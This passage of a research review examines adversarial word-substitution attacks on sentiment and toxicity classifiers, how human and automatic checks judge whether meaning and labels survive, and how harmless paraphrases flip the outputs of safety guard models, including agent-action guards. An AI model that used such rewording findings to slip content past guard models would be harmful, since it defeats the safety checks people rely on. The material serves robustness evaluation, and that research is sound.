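The last two columns also give direct evidence that searching for flips concentrates label changes. Of the 170 reviews that people edited, about 83 flipped, and readers judged that about 35 of those had changed sentiment. Among the 87 that didn't flip, about 9 had changed. By the readers' judgment, sentiment changed in 26% of all the edited reviews but in 42% of the flips. Counting only the flips would therefore greatly overstate how often editing changed the sentiment. BAE and GeneticAttack show the same pattern with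 smaller numbers. If the readers were right about the 9 reviews that changed sentiment without flipping, the model should have changed its output on them but did not.

These results are far more favourable to TextFooler than those in TCAB. Mozes and colleagues found that 93% of its flips on IMDB reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 41% in TCAB. The classifiers differed, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the gap, and both groups used a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Mozes and colleagues did check their readers on the unaltered reviews, where the average ratings correlated closely with the stored labels (0.89, where 1 is perfect). Their figure is also more plausible for reviews of this length, because TextFooler typically changes about one word in twenty and leaves the rest of the reviewer's complaints or compliments in place.

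If the 93% figure is right, how well TextFooler works depends heavily on what counts as a valid attack. Morris and colleagues' raters gave it only 3.41 out of 5 for preserving meaning on IMDB reviews. But if an attack only has to preserve the label, about 92% of the attacks on these reviews would be valid successes (99.4% × 93%), each a real error by the model. The result for short reviews is less certain, since the two label checks gave 92% and 43%.

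### Reversed or unreadable

A text that fails a label check doesn't necessarily have the opposite label. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) say a good altered text must fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally and keep its label. They scored the first three automatically but held that only people can judge whether the label is kept. They tested six attacks on sentiment classifiers. Most fooled the classifiers but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the label properly.

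To compare attacks fairly, they tuned each one to lower the classifier's accuracy to about the same level before judging the quality of its texts. An attack that reduces accuracy to 70% will usually look worse on fluency and similarity than the same attack when it reduces accuracy only to 90%, so ratings collected at different success rates can't be compared directly.

In a 2021 study of a program that rewrites reviews, the same team had two annotators check small samples of Yelp reviews from successive versions of the program. Xu and colleagues let the annotators answer that they couldn't judge the sentiment. For an early version, the annotators confirmed the original sentiment in only 12% of the texts, found the opposite sentiment in 8% and couldn't decide about the other 80%. Readers given only the 12% figure might wrongly conclude that the program usually reversed opinions. For the final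 version, the annotators confirmed the original sentiment in 68% of the texts, found the opposite in 2% and couldn't decide about 30%.

In the main test, crowdworkers judged 50 successful attacks for each of three methods at each of two success levels. They assessed whether the altered text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. They also judged the naturalness and sentiment of 50 unaltered reviews, and their sentiment judgments usually agreed with the reviewers' own ratings. TextFooler scored best on paraphrase and naturalness, but the researchers' own program was best at keeping the sentiment.

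An example from the same study shows how a text can lose some of its meaning but keep its sentiment. A reviewer describes a business as "hard to deal with" and warns of "plenty of headaches". TextFooler replaced "hard" with "tough", which preserves both meaning and sentiment. HotFlip, the third method, replaced "hard" with "ginko", which makes that part of the sentence meaningless, but the warning about headaches still makes the reviewer's opinion clear.

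### An automatic score for attacks on misinformation classifiers

An attack can also get a high automatic score when its edits change what a text claims. In a shared task at the 2024 CheckThat! lab on fact-checking, several teams competed on the same data to alter texts so that classifiers for misinformation and similar material would change their outputs.

The organisers ranked the attacks by BODEGA score, which is the product of three numbers, averaged over all the texts. The first is 1 if the output flips and 0 if it doesn't. The second is an estimate of similarity in meaning from BLEURT, a model trained to predict how people would rate two sentences. The third is 1 minus the ratio of character edits to the length of the longer text. An attack scores high if it flips many outputs with small edits and the BLEURT estimates are also high.

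Suppose an attack changes "The vaccine is safe for children" to "The vaccine is unsafe for children". Two inserted letters in a sentence of 34 characters give a character score of 0.94. Even if BLEURT gave only 0.7, the product would be 0.66, which is still fairly high although the meaning has been reversed, and the scoring has no step that would reject the sentence.

### Meaning and label results side by side

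In this table, a dash means that the researchers did not ask the question.

| Study and texts | Did the meaning survive? | Did the label survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: 100 short film reviews, TextFooler | 0.91 out of 1 for similarity | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues: 100 texts per attack and dataset | TextFooler 3.28 out of 5, GeneticAttack 2.70 | – |
| Hauser and colleagues: 100 replacements in context per attack, news and Yelp reviews | 3% to 24% of replacements acceptable; 1% to 4% of whole attacks by calculation | – |
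| Asthana and colleagues: sentiment, twelve attacks | – | 48% to 52% |
| Asthana and colleagues: abuse, twelve attacks | – | about 81% |
| Mozes and colleagues: flips among 170 IMDB reviews | – | 82% to 93% for programs, 58% for people |
| Xu and colleagues (2021): 50 Yelp reviews per method and success level | TextFooler best of three | Their own program best of three |

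## Can a stricter threshold or a better judge tell which changes keep the label?

A similarity filter can accept a text whose label has changed, and it can reject a faithful rewording that shares few words with the original. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives an example of both mistakes. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly identical in meaning, at 0.96 out of 1. With the embedding model gte-base-en-v1.5, the two headlines have a cosine similarity of 0.82, while the first headline and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.94. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject the paraphrase and accept the negation. A threshold of 0.95 would reject both, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept both.

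### Thresholds chosen by readers

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose their thresholds. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosine of the words' counter-fitted vectors. Based on this comparison, they raised TextFooler's minimum word cosine from 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, the average rater agreed that the changes had preserved the meaning.

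"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" made TFAdjusted by adding a grammar checker and stricter thresholds for word and sentence similarity to TextFooler. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for preserving meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB reviews, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp reviews and from 3.37 to 4.18 on one-sentence film reviews. But the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp.

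A more thorough search barely helped because the filters left few flips to find. On the short film reviews, replacing TextFooler's search with GeneticAttack's raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while increasing the queries per review from 27 to about 4,400.

Morris and colleagues measured the 0.98 threshold with a BERT sentence encoder tuned on natural language inference data and then on graded similarity ratings, whereas TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. The same cosine similarity can mean different things in the two encoders, so 0.98 isn't a general standard for sameness of meaning.

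An average rating also guarantees little about any single pair. If three quarters of the texts scored 5 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 4, even though a quarter had completely lost their meaning. The real ratings were probably less extreme, but on average only 5.6 of the ten raters chose the most popular answer. The Yelp average of 3.94 was also slightly below the researchers' own standard of 4.

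### Which filter did the work

To find out how much each filter contributed, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time and attacked BERT again.

| Filters in use | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original filters | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All three strict filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict filters without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
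| Strict filters without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Strict filters without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word threshold mattered most. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDB slightly more often than the original TextFooler had, despite a sentence threshold of 0.98. This may be because, under the averaging formula for sentence embeddings, each word affects the cosine less in a longer text. Replacing one word with an unrelated one lowers the cosine to 0.95 in a 20-word review, but an attacker could replace four words with unrelated ones in a 231-word IMDB review and still score above 0.98. Consistent with this, the sentence threshold was least effective on the longest texts.

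Hauser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a word filter to attacks that had none. They required each new word to have a counter-fitted cosine of at least 0.5 with the word it replaced, which is TextFooler's lenient setting. On Yelp, this cut the success rate of PWWS from 92% to 33%, of BERT-Attack from 93% to 50%, and of BAE from 31.5% to 0.4%. BAE already had the strictest sentence threshold of the four attacks they studied, but nearly all its successes depended on replacement words below that cosine cutoff.

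Word thresholds work better because a word's score doesn't depend on the length of the text around it, and because counter-fitting pushes listed antonyms apart. They can't be used to judge a rewording that changes the sentence's structure, because its words no longer match the original's one to one.

### What a strict filter throws away

Hauser and colleagues objected that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 reject many valid changes. They had raters judge 400 replacements in context, grouped the replacements by cosine similarity in steps of 0.05, and calculated how many in each group the raters accepted. Acceptance rose strongly with both word and sentence cosine, so the scores are informative, but the raters also accepted some replacements that the strict thresholds would discard.

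The curves should be read with caution, because only 47 of the 400 replacements were acceptable and each step contains few of them. The sample pools four attacks, and TextFooler, whose words all score above 0.5, supplied 24 of the 47. Part of the rise with word cosine may therefore reflect which attack supplied the words. Hauser and colleagues also warn that each curve ignores the other score. Their objection is weaker for sentences than for words, because their sentence curve uses Google's encoder and the threshold of 0.98 was set on a different encoder.

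TextFooler flipped 85.0% of the IMDB reviews in the study by Morris and colleagues. The two label checks in other studies found that 41% and 93% of its IMDB texts had kept their sentiment. If those rates applied here, between 35% and 79% of the reviews would have had a flip that was a real model error. TFAdjusted, which uses a stricter filter, found flips for only 13.9%, so even on the lower estimate it missed at least 60% of the errors. This calculation is rough because the classifiers differed, but it suggests that a filter strict enough to preserve meaning is much too strict for estimating how often a sentiment classifier errs.

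In a sample of ten attacks on short film reviews, TFAdjusted's strict filters excluded what looks like a real error along with a real change of meaning. One review says that a film "could be a passable date film" for people who like religious films. TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and BERT's output went from negative (99.1%) to positive (86.6%), although the compliment is about as faint as before. In another review, which praises a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling, TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous". TFAdjusted found no flip for either review.

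Training on the altered texts provides weak evidence that strict filters produce cleaner data. TextFooler generated 7,382 altered texts from 9,595 film reviews, and TFAdjusted generated 825. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Wrong labels on many of TextFooler's texts would lower accuracy, but a large quantity of clumsy English might too. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

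### An encoder built from classifiers

Researchers can change what the score measures instead of raising the threshold. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) trained more than 40 small classifiers with fastText, a program that represents a text mainly by averaging its word vectors. They kept the seven that together best matched the human ratings of 400 altered pairs from Morris and colleagues' study. These had learned tasks such as sentiment, emotion, natural language inference and sorting programming questions. The new encoder, SPE, averages the seven classifiers' embeddings.

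Google's encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.90, while SPE gives them 0.63. For "good" and "tasty", Google's encoder gives 0.89 and SPE gives 0.95. "Tasty" is an odd word for a film, but it is still praise, so SPE's score is closer to a test of whether the label stays the same than of whether the meaning does.

Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler with each of three similarity measures against RoBERTa classifiers. For each combination of measure and classifier, five readers rated how similar in meaning up to 100 altered texts were to the originals, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers accepted a text if its average rating was at least 2.5. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of texts for which the attack found a change that flipped the label, and the second is the estimated share for which it found one that also met the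 rating threshold.

| Texts | Google's encoder | BERTScore | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 96.4% → 41.5% | 92.7% → 38.9% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% → 7.2% | 89.8% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 64.2% → 18.6% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.8% → 37.5% | 65.6% → 45.9% |

SPE did better on all four datasets while reducing the number of flips only slightly. But on Yelp, readers still rejected more than half of the flips it let through. Combining it with TFAdjusted's other constraints brought the two figures much closer together on film reviews (12.6% and 11.8%), but, as usual, the stricter combination found few flips.

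Some of the advantage may come from overlap between training and test data. One of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, and another on SST-2, which contains sentences from the same collection as the short film reviews. The gains on the two sets of tweets are better evidence, since none of the seven was trained to detect offensive language or hate speech.

The overlap can also hide model errors. Suppose the attacked classifier and SPE's sentiment classifiers have learned the same wrong association from the same reviews, such as treating a neutral word as praise. When an attack inserts that word, the attacked classifier's output flips, but SPE's embedding moves too, so the filter rejects the text as a change of meaning and the evaluation never counts the error. A filter built from classifiers is therefore best at finding errors that those classifiers don't share.

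### Teaching encoders about negation and polarity

Cosine misses polarity because the part of the embedding that encodes it is small, so another approach is to enlarge that part. Cao does this without retraining the encoder. The cosine of two embeddings is a sum with one term per dimension, which makes it possible to calculate how much each dimension helps to separate paraphrases from negations. For a text T, its paraphrase P and its negation N, the contribution of dimension k is

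v_k = (its term in cos(T, P)) − (its term in cos(T, N)).

Cao averages v_k over some training examples, divides by the largest average, and gives each dimension the weight

w_k = exp(a·v_k) / Σ_j exp(a·v_j),

where the constant a controls how strongly the weights favour dimensions that register negation. Multiplying each embedding by these weights before computing the cosine gives the new score. For tasks where the topic matters more, users can go back to the original embeddings.

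Eight recent encoders averaged 59.2% on SemAntoNeg, where random guessing scores 33.3%. Weights learned from 200 of its items raised the average to 73.7%, and 1,000 items raised it to 75.2%. But weights learned from simpler negations, which a program made by adding or deleting words such as "not", raised the original average by only 2.4 points. The correction helps mostly with the kind of change it was trained on, and an attack program can choose other kinds.

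*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, the 2025 study that used negated sentences as hard negatives, retrained the MPNet encoder. A language model wrote four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. Training moved the hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school", closer to the original and the negated ones farther away. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Training lowered the first score to 0.39 and raised the second to 0.85.

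This training raised the average over four negation benchmarks from 32.1 to 54.2, but lowered scores on general retrieval from 43.1 to 35.8 and on standard similarity tests from 80.3 to 77.5. It also teaches the encoder to place hedged sentences close to the unhedged versions, which can cause label errors because a hedge such as "supposedly" can turn praise for a restaurant into a complaint.

For sentiment, Jørgensen and Breitung (2025), in *Margins in Contrastive Learning*, tuned encoders on triples of an anchor A, a similar sentence P with the same label, and a similar sentence N with the opposite label. Training reduces the loss

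max(‖A − P‖ − ‖A − N‖ + λ, 0),

where λ, the margin, is how much further away the opposite must be. They then retrieved the 16 nearest sentences to each test sentence and measured how many shared its label, giving more weight to the nearest. For a small encoder called E5 on short film reviews, this score rose from 81.5 to 91.9 with a margin of 0.1. The retrieved sentences' similarity to the test sentence, as measured by the original encoder, fell only from 85.5 to 83.7. With a margin of 5, the default, both results were worse.

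The trade-off was worse for MiniLM, a popular encoder, whose similarity score fell from 46.6 to 35.2. The method also needs a lot of labelled data. Averaged over all encoders and settings, 2,000 training examples barely changed the label score, and most of the improvement came only with 20,000 or more.

A polarity-aware encoder learns the labels of one task, so a single score no longer has to serve every task. Jørgensen and Breitung trained separate encoders for film sentiment and for telling sarcastic headlines from serious ones. But an encoder that has learned sentiment labels from thousands of examples is nearly a sentiment classifier itself, and it can make the same mistakes as the classifier under attack.

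### Entailment models

A natural language inference model can check whether two texts mean the same thing by testing whether each follows from the other. It reads both texts together, so it doesn't have to compress each into a vector before it can detect a "not".

Such a check tests whether the meaning stays the same, so it would reject changes that keep the label, such as replacing "a great film" with "a great song". Training on inference data seems to help with opposites, as the SemAntoNeg results showed.

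An entailment model is also a text classifier, so small changes in wording can flip its output too. Morris and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT models trained on two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and it flipped 94.5% and 95.1% of their correct outputs. Some of those edits will have changed the right answer, but with the strict filters the attack still succeeded 7.2% and 14.8% of the time. An attack on a sentiment classifier wouldn't normally search for the entailment model's errors, but it would if it used that model as its filter, because it would keep trying rewordings until one passed. The same applies to any automatic judge inside the search, so a judge is safer as a check on the finished texts.

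### Language models as judges

The most direct automatic check is to ask a strong language model to label the altered text. *LBA* does this with GPT-4o. The paper's "consistency rate" is the share of successful altered texts that GPT-4o gives the original's true label. Like the volunteers' answers in the same study, this rate is evidence only about the label, not the meaning.

The table compares its answers with those of the ten volunteers for texts from five attacks on BERT. HLA, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack are older methods that, like LBA, use only the classifier's chosen label, not its confidence.

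| Attack | Short film reviews: GPT-4o | Short film reviews: volunteers | IMDB: GPT-4o | IMDB: volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

A consistency rate of 66% doesn't mean that 34% of the labels changed, because GPT-4o also makes mistakes on unaltered texts. It was right on 91.5% of the original short reviews. With two categories, if q is the share of labels that really changed and the judge is right with probability a on every text, the consistency rate is c = (1 − q)a + q(1 − a), which gives

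q = (a − c) / (2a − 1).

For a = 0.915, the rates on the short reviews imply that 30% to 37% of the labels changed. This estimate assumes that GPT-4o is as accurate on altered texts as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful because it reported fully understanding only 28% to 38% of the altered short reviews. If its accuracy on them were 80%, the estimate would be 23% to 32%.

The same calculation for the IMDB reviews gives changes of only about 2% to 5% for every attack except HLA. This supports the finding that people usually still see the original sentiment in a long review after a word-level attack, and it suggests that the 52% reported for IMDB in *TCAB* is too low.

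The judge and the volunteers differ by at most 4.2 points in the table, which is encouraging but limited evidence that they agree. The volunteers read only 50 texts per attack and dataset, and those came from attacks with a larger query budget. Similar averages also don't imply agreement on individual texts. Two judges could each confirm 66% of the same set of texts and still disagree on as many as 68% of them.

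A judge may also work better when asked for a label or a choice than when asked for a similarity score. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose between two documents for queries that depend on negation. It ranked both documents correctly for 74% of the query pairs, compared with 41% for the retrained encoder. When it had to rate the similarity of two sentences with a number, its ratings correlated at 0.44 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for the encoder.

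Language models can be fooled by altered texts too. *LBA* also attacked a model it calls GPT-4o, apparently a smaller version than the judge, and flipped 71.7% of its outputs on short film reviews and 50.7% on Yelp reviews. The attacks replaced between a fifth and a third of the words, so many of the new answers may have been correct. The result still shows that a judge of this kind changes its answer under the same sorts of edits as the classifier it is supposed to check.

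The serious risk is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose an attack produces 100 flips, of which 60 are model errors and 40 are correct responses to a changed label. A judge that is right 90% of the time, independently of the classifier, would count 54 of the 60 errors and wrongly add 4 of the 40 correct responses, for a total of 58, close to the true 60. Now suppose the judge misreads 20 of the 60 errors in the same way as the classifier, perhaps because both have learned to associate an unusual synonym with praise. It would count 36 of the other 40 errors and still wrongly add 4 correct responses, for a total of 40. That is a third below the true number, so the classifier would look more robust than it is.

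Testing the judge on ordinary reviews wouldn't reveal shared mistakes, because the attack has selected texts that at least one model gets wrong. To find these mistakes, researchers have to get people to label the same flipped texts that the judge labeled, and then compare the two sets of labels text by text.

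## How do ordinary rewordings affect toxicity and safety classifiers?

Comparing flipped outputs with human labels is harder for toxicity than for film reviews, because whether a comment counts as toxic depends on the cut-off, the reader and the context, and a politer wording can make the same message less toxic. These problems also affect guard models, the classifiers that check AI systems for safety. Two recent studies of guard models give very different estimates of how often harmless rewordings flip the output, probably largely because they reworded different things and counted flips differently.

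### Where toxicity begins

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". Five people rated each comment. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Literacy*, used machine scores. They counted how many of 19,906 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, where each text has a toxicity score between 0 and 1, scored above different cut-offs.

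| Texts | What counts as toxic | Share that is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments, rated by people | "slightly toxic" or worse | 47% |
| Online comments, rated by people | "very toxic" or worse | 8% |
| Sentence openings, scored by a machine | score above 0.3 | 35.6% |
| Sentence openings, scored by a machine | score above 0.5 | 21.8% |
| Sentence openings, scored by a machine | score above 0.7 | 12.4% |

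Whether a rewording changes a comment's true label can depend on the cut-off. If the rewording lowers the comment's average rating from 3.2 to 2.8 out of 5, the label changes with a cut-off of 3 but not with a cut-off of 2 or 4.

The choice of comments matters too. In a dataset that *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) analyses, 7.9% of all comments were toxic, compared with 38.5% of those with at least ten annotators.

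### Disagreement between readers

*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier figures for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.5 for comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech.

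*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) attributes disagreement to differences between raters, problems with the comment, unclear instructions and chance. Differences between raters can be systematic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared African American and LGBTQ raters with a control group. The groups' average ratings differed by at least one point on more than 12% of comments for toxicity, but on fewer than 1% for threats or profanity. Of the comments they disagreed about, 71% mentioned identity groups, compared with about 50% of those they agreed about.

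More careful annotation removes only some of this disagreement. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxicity in context, annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and marked different answers that were equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators accepted that their fellow annotators had understood the comment.

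A label decided by majority vote can change even if the text doesn't. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, raters agreed only about 65% of the time on comments that Google's Perspective model scored between 0.5 and 0.6 for toxicity. If each rater had a 65% chance of calling such a comment "not toxic", two panels of five would give it opposite labels 36% of the time. With an 80% chance, they would still differ 11% of the time. If a study showed the original to one panel and the rewording to another, these differences would be counted as label changes. TCAB's abuse ratings may have the same problem.

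Kumar and colleagues deliberately included many comments that were likely to divide readers, so their overall figures don't describe an ordinary feed. They report some form of disagreement on 85% of the comments, but some disagreement is common with five raters. Even if each rater had an 80% chance of giving the same answer, two thirds of the comments would have at least one dissenter.

### Context, politeness and safety labels

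Toxicity also depends on where a comment appears. "Good riddance" is harmless below a news story about the end of a tax but cruel below one about a death. Tone matters too. Changing "Shut up, nobody cares" to "I don't think this interests many people" keeps much the same message but removes most of the hostility. A check for preserved meaning might accept this rewording, but a classifier that changes its output from toxic to non-toxic is probably right.

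*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) includes the sentence "the immigration system in the USA is full of absurdities". A classifier labelled it non-toxic, but switched to toxic when "USA" was changed to "us". Readers may disagree with the sentence, but few would say that this edit made it toxic.

Safety labels can be just as debatable. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, examines prompts labeled safe that the model flagged as unsafe. Some are clear errors, where the model flagged figurative uses of words such as "punish". Others mention lethal methods or planned theft, and the paper describes the model's output as defensible and attributes the disagreement to the benchmark's labels. That may be right, but the developers are judging their own model's errors.

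### Six guard models and their paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested small and large versions of three open guard models, LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, on paraphrases of real text rather than the simulated embedding drift discussed earlier. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, responded to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups. Qwen then paraphrased each response, with instructions to keep its "original meaning and tone", and judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning.

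A guard model computes the probability that a text is safe and labels the text "safe" if that probability is at least 0.5. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, so the model labeled the first refusal safe and the second unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos measured the label flip rate, the share of responses with at least one paraphrase labeled differently from the original. They calculated it separately for responses that the guard scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more).

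| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

These figures suggest that a harmless rewording can often turn a confidently unsafe label into a safe one. But the rates look high because the study counted a response as flipped if even one of its paraphrases flipped, so the rate grows with the number of paraphrases. With ten independent paraphrases per response, a 6.7% chance of a flip for each one gives a label flip rate of 50%.

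The unsafe groups also seem to be small. The tables give percentages without counts, but the two Granite models' rates of 60.00% and 35.71% match 3 out of 5 and 5 out of 14 responses, or multiples of those counts. The safe group must be much larger, because 0.06% is about one response in 1,700. If the unsafe group had only five responses, one response would change the rate by 20 percentage points.

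### Did the paraphrases keep the label?

The same small model wrote and approved the paraphrases, so it could have made the same mistake twice. As a judge, it was instructed to compare meaning "regardless of style", but style is part of what makes a text toxic.

Pinneri and Louizos validated the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark, not on safety labels. At their working threshold, only 64% of the pairs the judge approved had the required human rating of at least 4 out of 5. The precision of over 90% they cite comes from a much stricter setting, where the judge accepted only 6.5% of the true pairs.

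The judge's approvals would probably be more reliable on real paraphrases, because only a quarter of the benchmark's pairs met the standard. It wrongly approved about 10% of the others. If 80% of Qwen's paraphrases are faithful and the judge's error rates are the same, about 96% of those it approves will be faithful. But with ten approved paraphrases per response, 36% of responses would still have at least one unfaithful paraphrase. Not all of these would change the safety label, but any that did could count as model errors in a label flip rate.

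Some of the published examples, from a further test with unusual styles, are doubtful paraphrases. When "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", LLaMA Guard 8B's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the original excludes everyone, while the paraphrase excludes only people without permission. When "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The lower score is reasonable because the first sentence could describe a legal rule, while the second is a familiar hostile phrase.

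Refusals that people wrote and checked give better evidence of model error. LLaMA Guard 8B gave the original refusal an average score of 0.999 across the prompts, and each of the 19 rewordings averaged at least 0.959. Yet for 14 of the rewordings, the score on at least one prompt differed from the original's by more than 0.5, which always puts the two scores on opposite sides of the threshold. These flips are hard to justify, because a rewording such as "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" is still a refusal. The high averages suggest that the flips were rare.

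The guards also take the user's prompt into account. A reply that agrees with the user, such as "That's a great point," can be safe after one prompt and unsafe after another, so Pinneri and Louizos used only prompts for which the original reply was safe.

### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guards to give every paraphrase of a response the same score. For n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, training reduces the loss

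L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where p̂ is a common target computed from the scores themselves. No human labels are necessary, but the choice of target matters.

Suppose a guard model gives five paraphrases safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.506, just above the threshold for safe, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to label all five safe, although it had labelled three of them unsafe. The researchers' method converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether they are skewed. Here a few high scores skew the distribution upwards, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.20. If a few low scores skew it downwards, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the distribution is roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th.

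Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but it also pushed scores upwards, and some models no longer scored any response as confidently unsafe. Average accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by 0.7% of its starting value for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. A low flip rate alone isn't enough to show that training has improved a guard, because a guard that labels everything safe never flips.

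With the skew-aware target, accuracy rose for five of the six guards, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. The average label flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. This average gives the three confidence groups equal weight, however, even though they probably differ greatly in size. The paper also reports flip rates for responses on either side of the 0.5 threshold, which give a different picture:

| Guard model | Flip rate if the original scored below 0.5: before → after | Flip rate if it scored 0.5 or above: before → after |
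|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.54% → 1.59% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.29% → 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.48% → 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.28% → 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.09% → 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.84% → 3.56% |

The flip rate on responses labelled safe rose for five of the six guards. If 2% of responses scored below 0.5 both before and after training, the overall rate for the small LLaMA Guard would have risen from 2.9% to 3.6%. The true shares may not be 2%, but the equal-weight average doesn't rule out an overall increase.

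Temperature scaling shows the weakness of that average. It divides every score's log-odds by a constant, which, as Pinneri and Louizos point out, cannot move a score across 0.5, so it cannot create or remove a flip. Yet it lowered ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1% by moving responses from one confidence group to another.

The researchers also tested styles they had not used in training, including legalese and pirate talk. Flip rates fell for all six guards in the confidently unsafe group but rose for three of them in the confidently safe group, including Granite Guardian 8B, whose rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

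### Rewording the request but not the action

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found much smaller effects. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email or making a payment, is safe. Their benchmark has 1,220 labelled steps, 352 of them unsafe, based on 58 user instructions. They reworded only the user's instruction and left the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and the label unchanged.

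Each instruction had six English versions: one with typing errors, four written by a language model in different styles, and one written by a person. Two other language models checked that each version asked for the same task, and a person read every version. The action stayed the same, so its correct label did too, as long as the instruction still gave the same permissions.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also included a placebo, a version in which only the blank spaces differed. They subtracted the placebo floor, the rate at which this meaningless change flipped the output, from the flip rate for each rewording. They ran the guards they accessed through cloud services three times to measure how much the outputs varied on the same text.

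| Guard | Flips after the placebo | Flips after each of the six rewordings | Average excess over the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 1.9–2.9% | +0.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1% | 5.7–6.4% | −0.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7% | 12.4–14.9% | +0.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8% | 4.3–6.1% | +1.4 |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | 4.6–6.4% | +1.4 |
| Safiron | 0.4% | 0.7–2.6% | +1.3 |
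| AgentDoG | 2.4% | 2.1–5.4% | +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6% | 2.4–7.1% | +3.5 |

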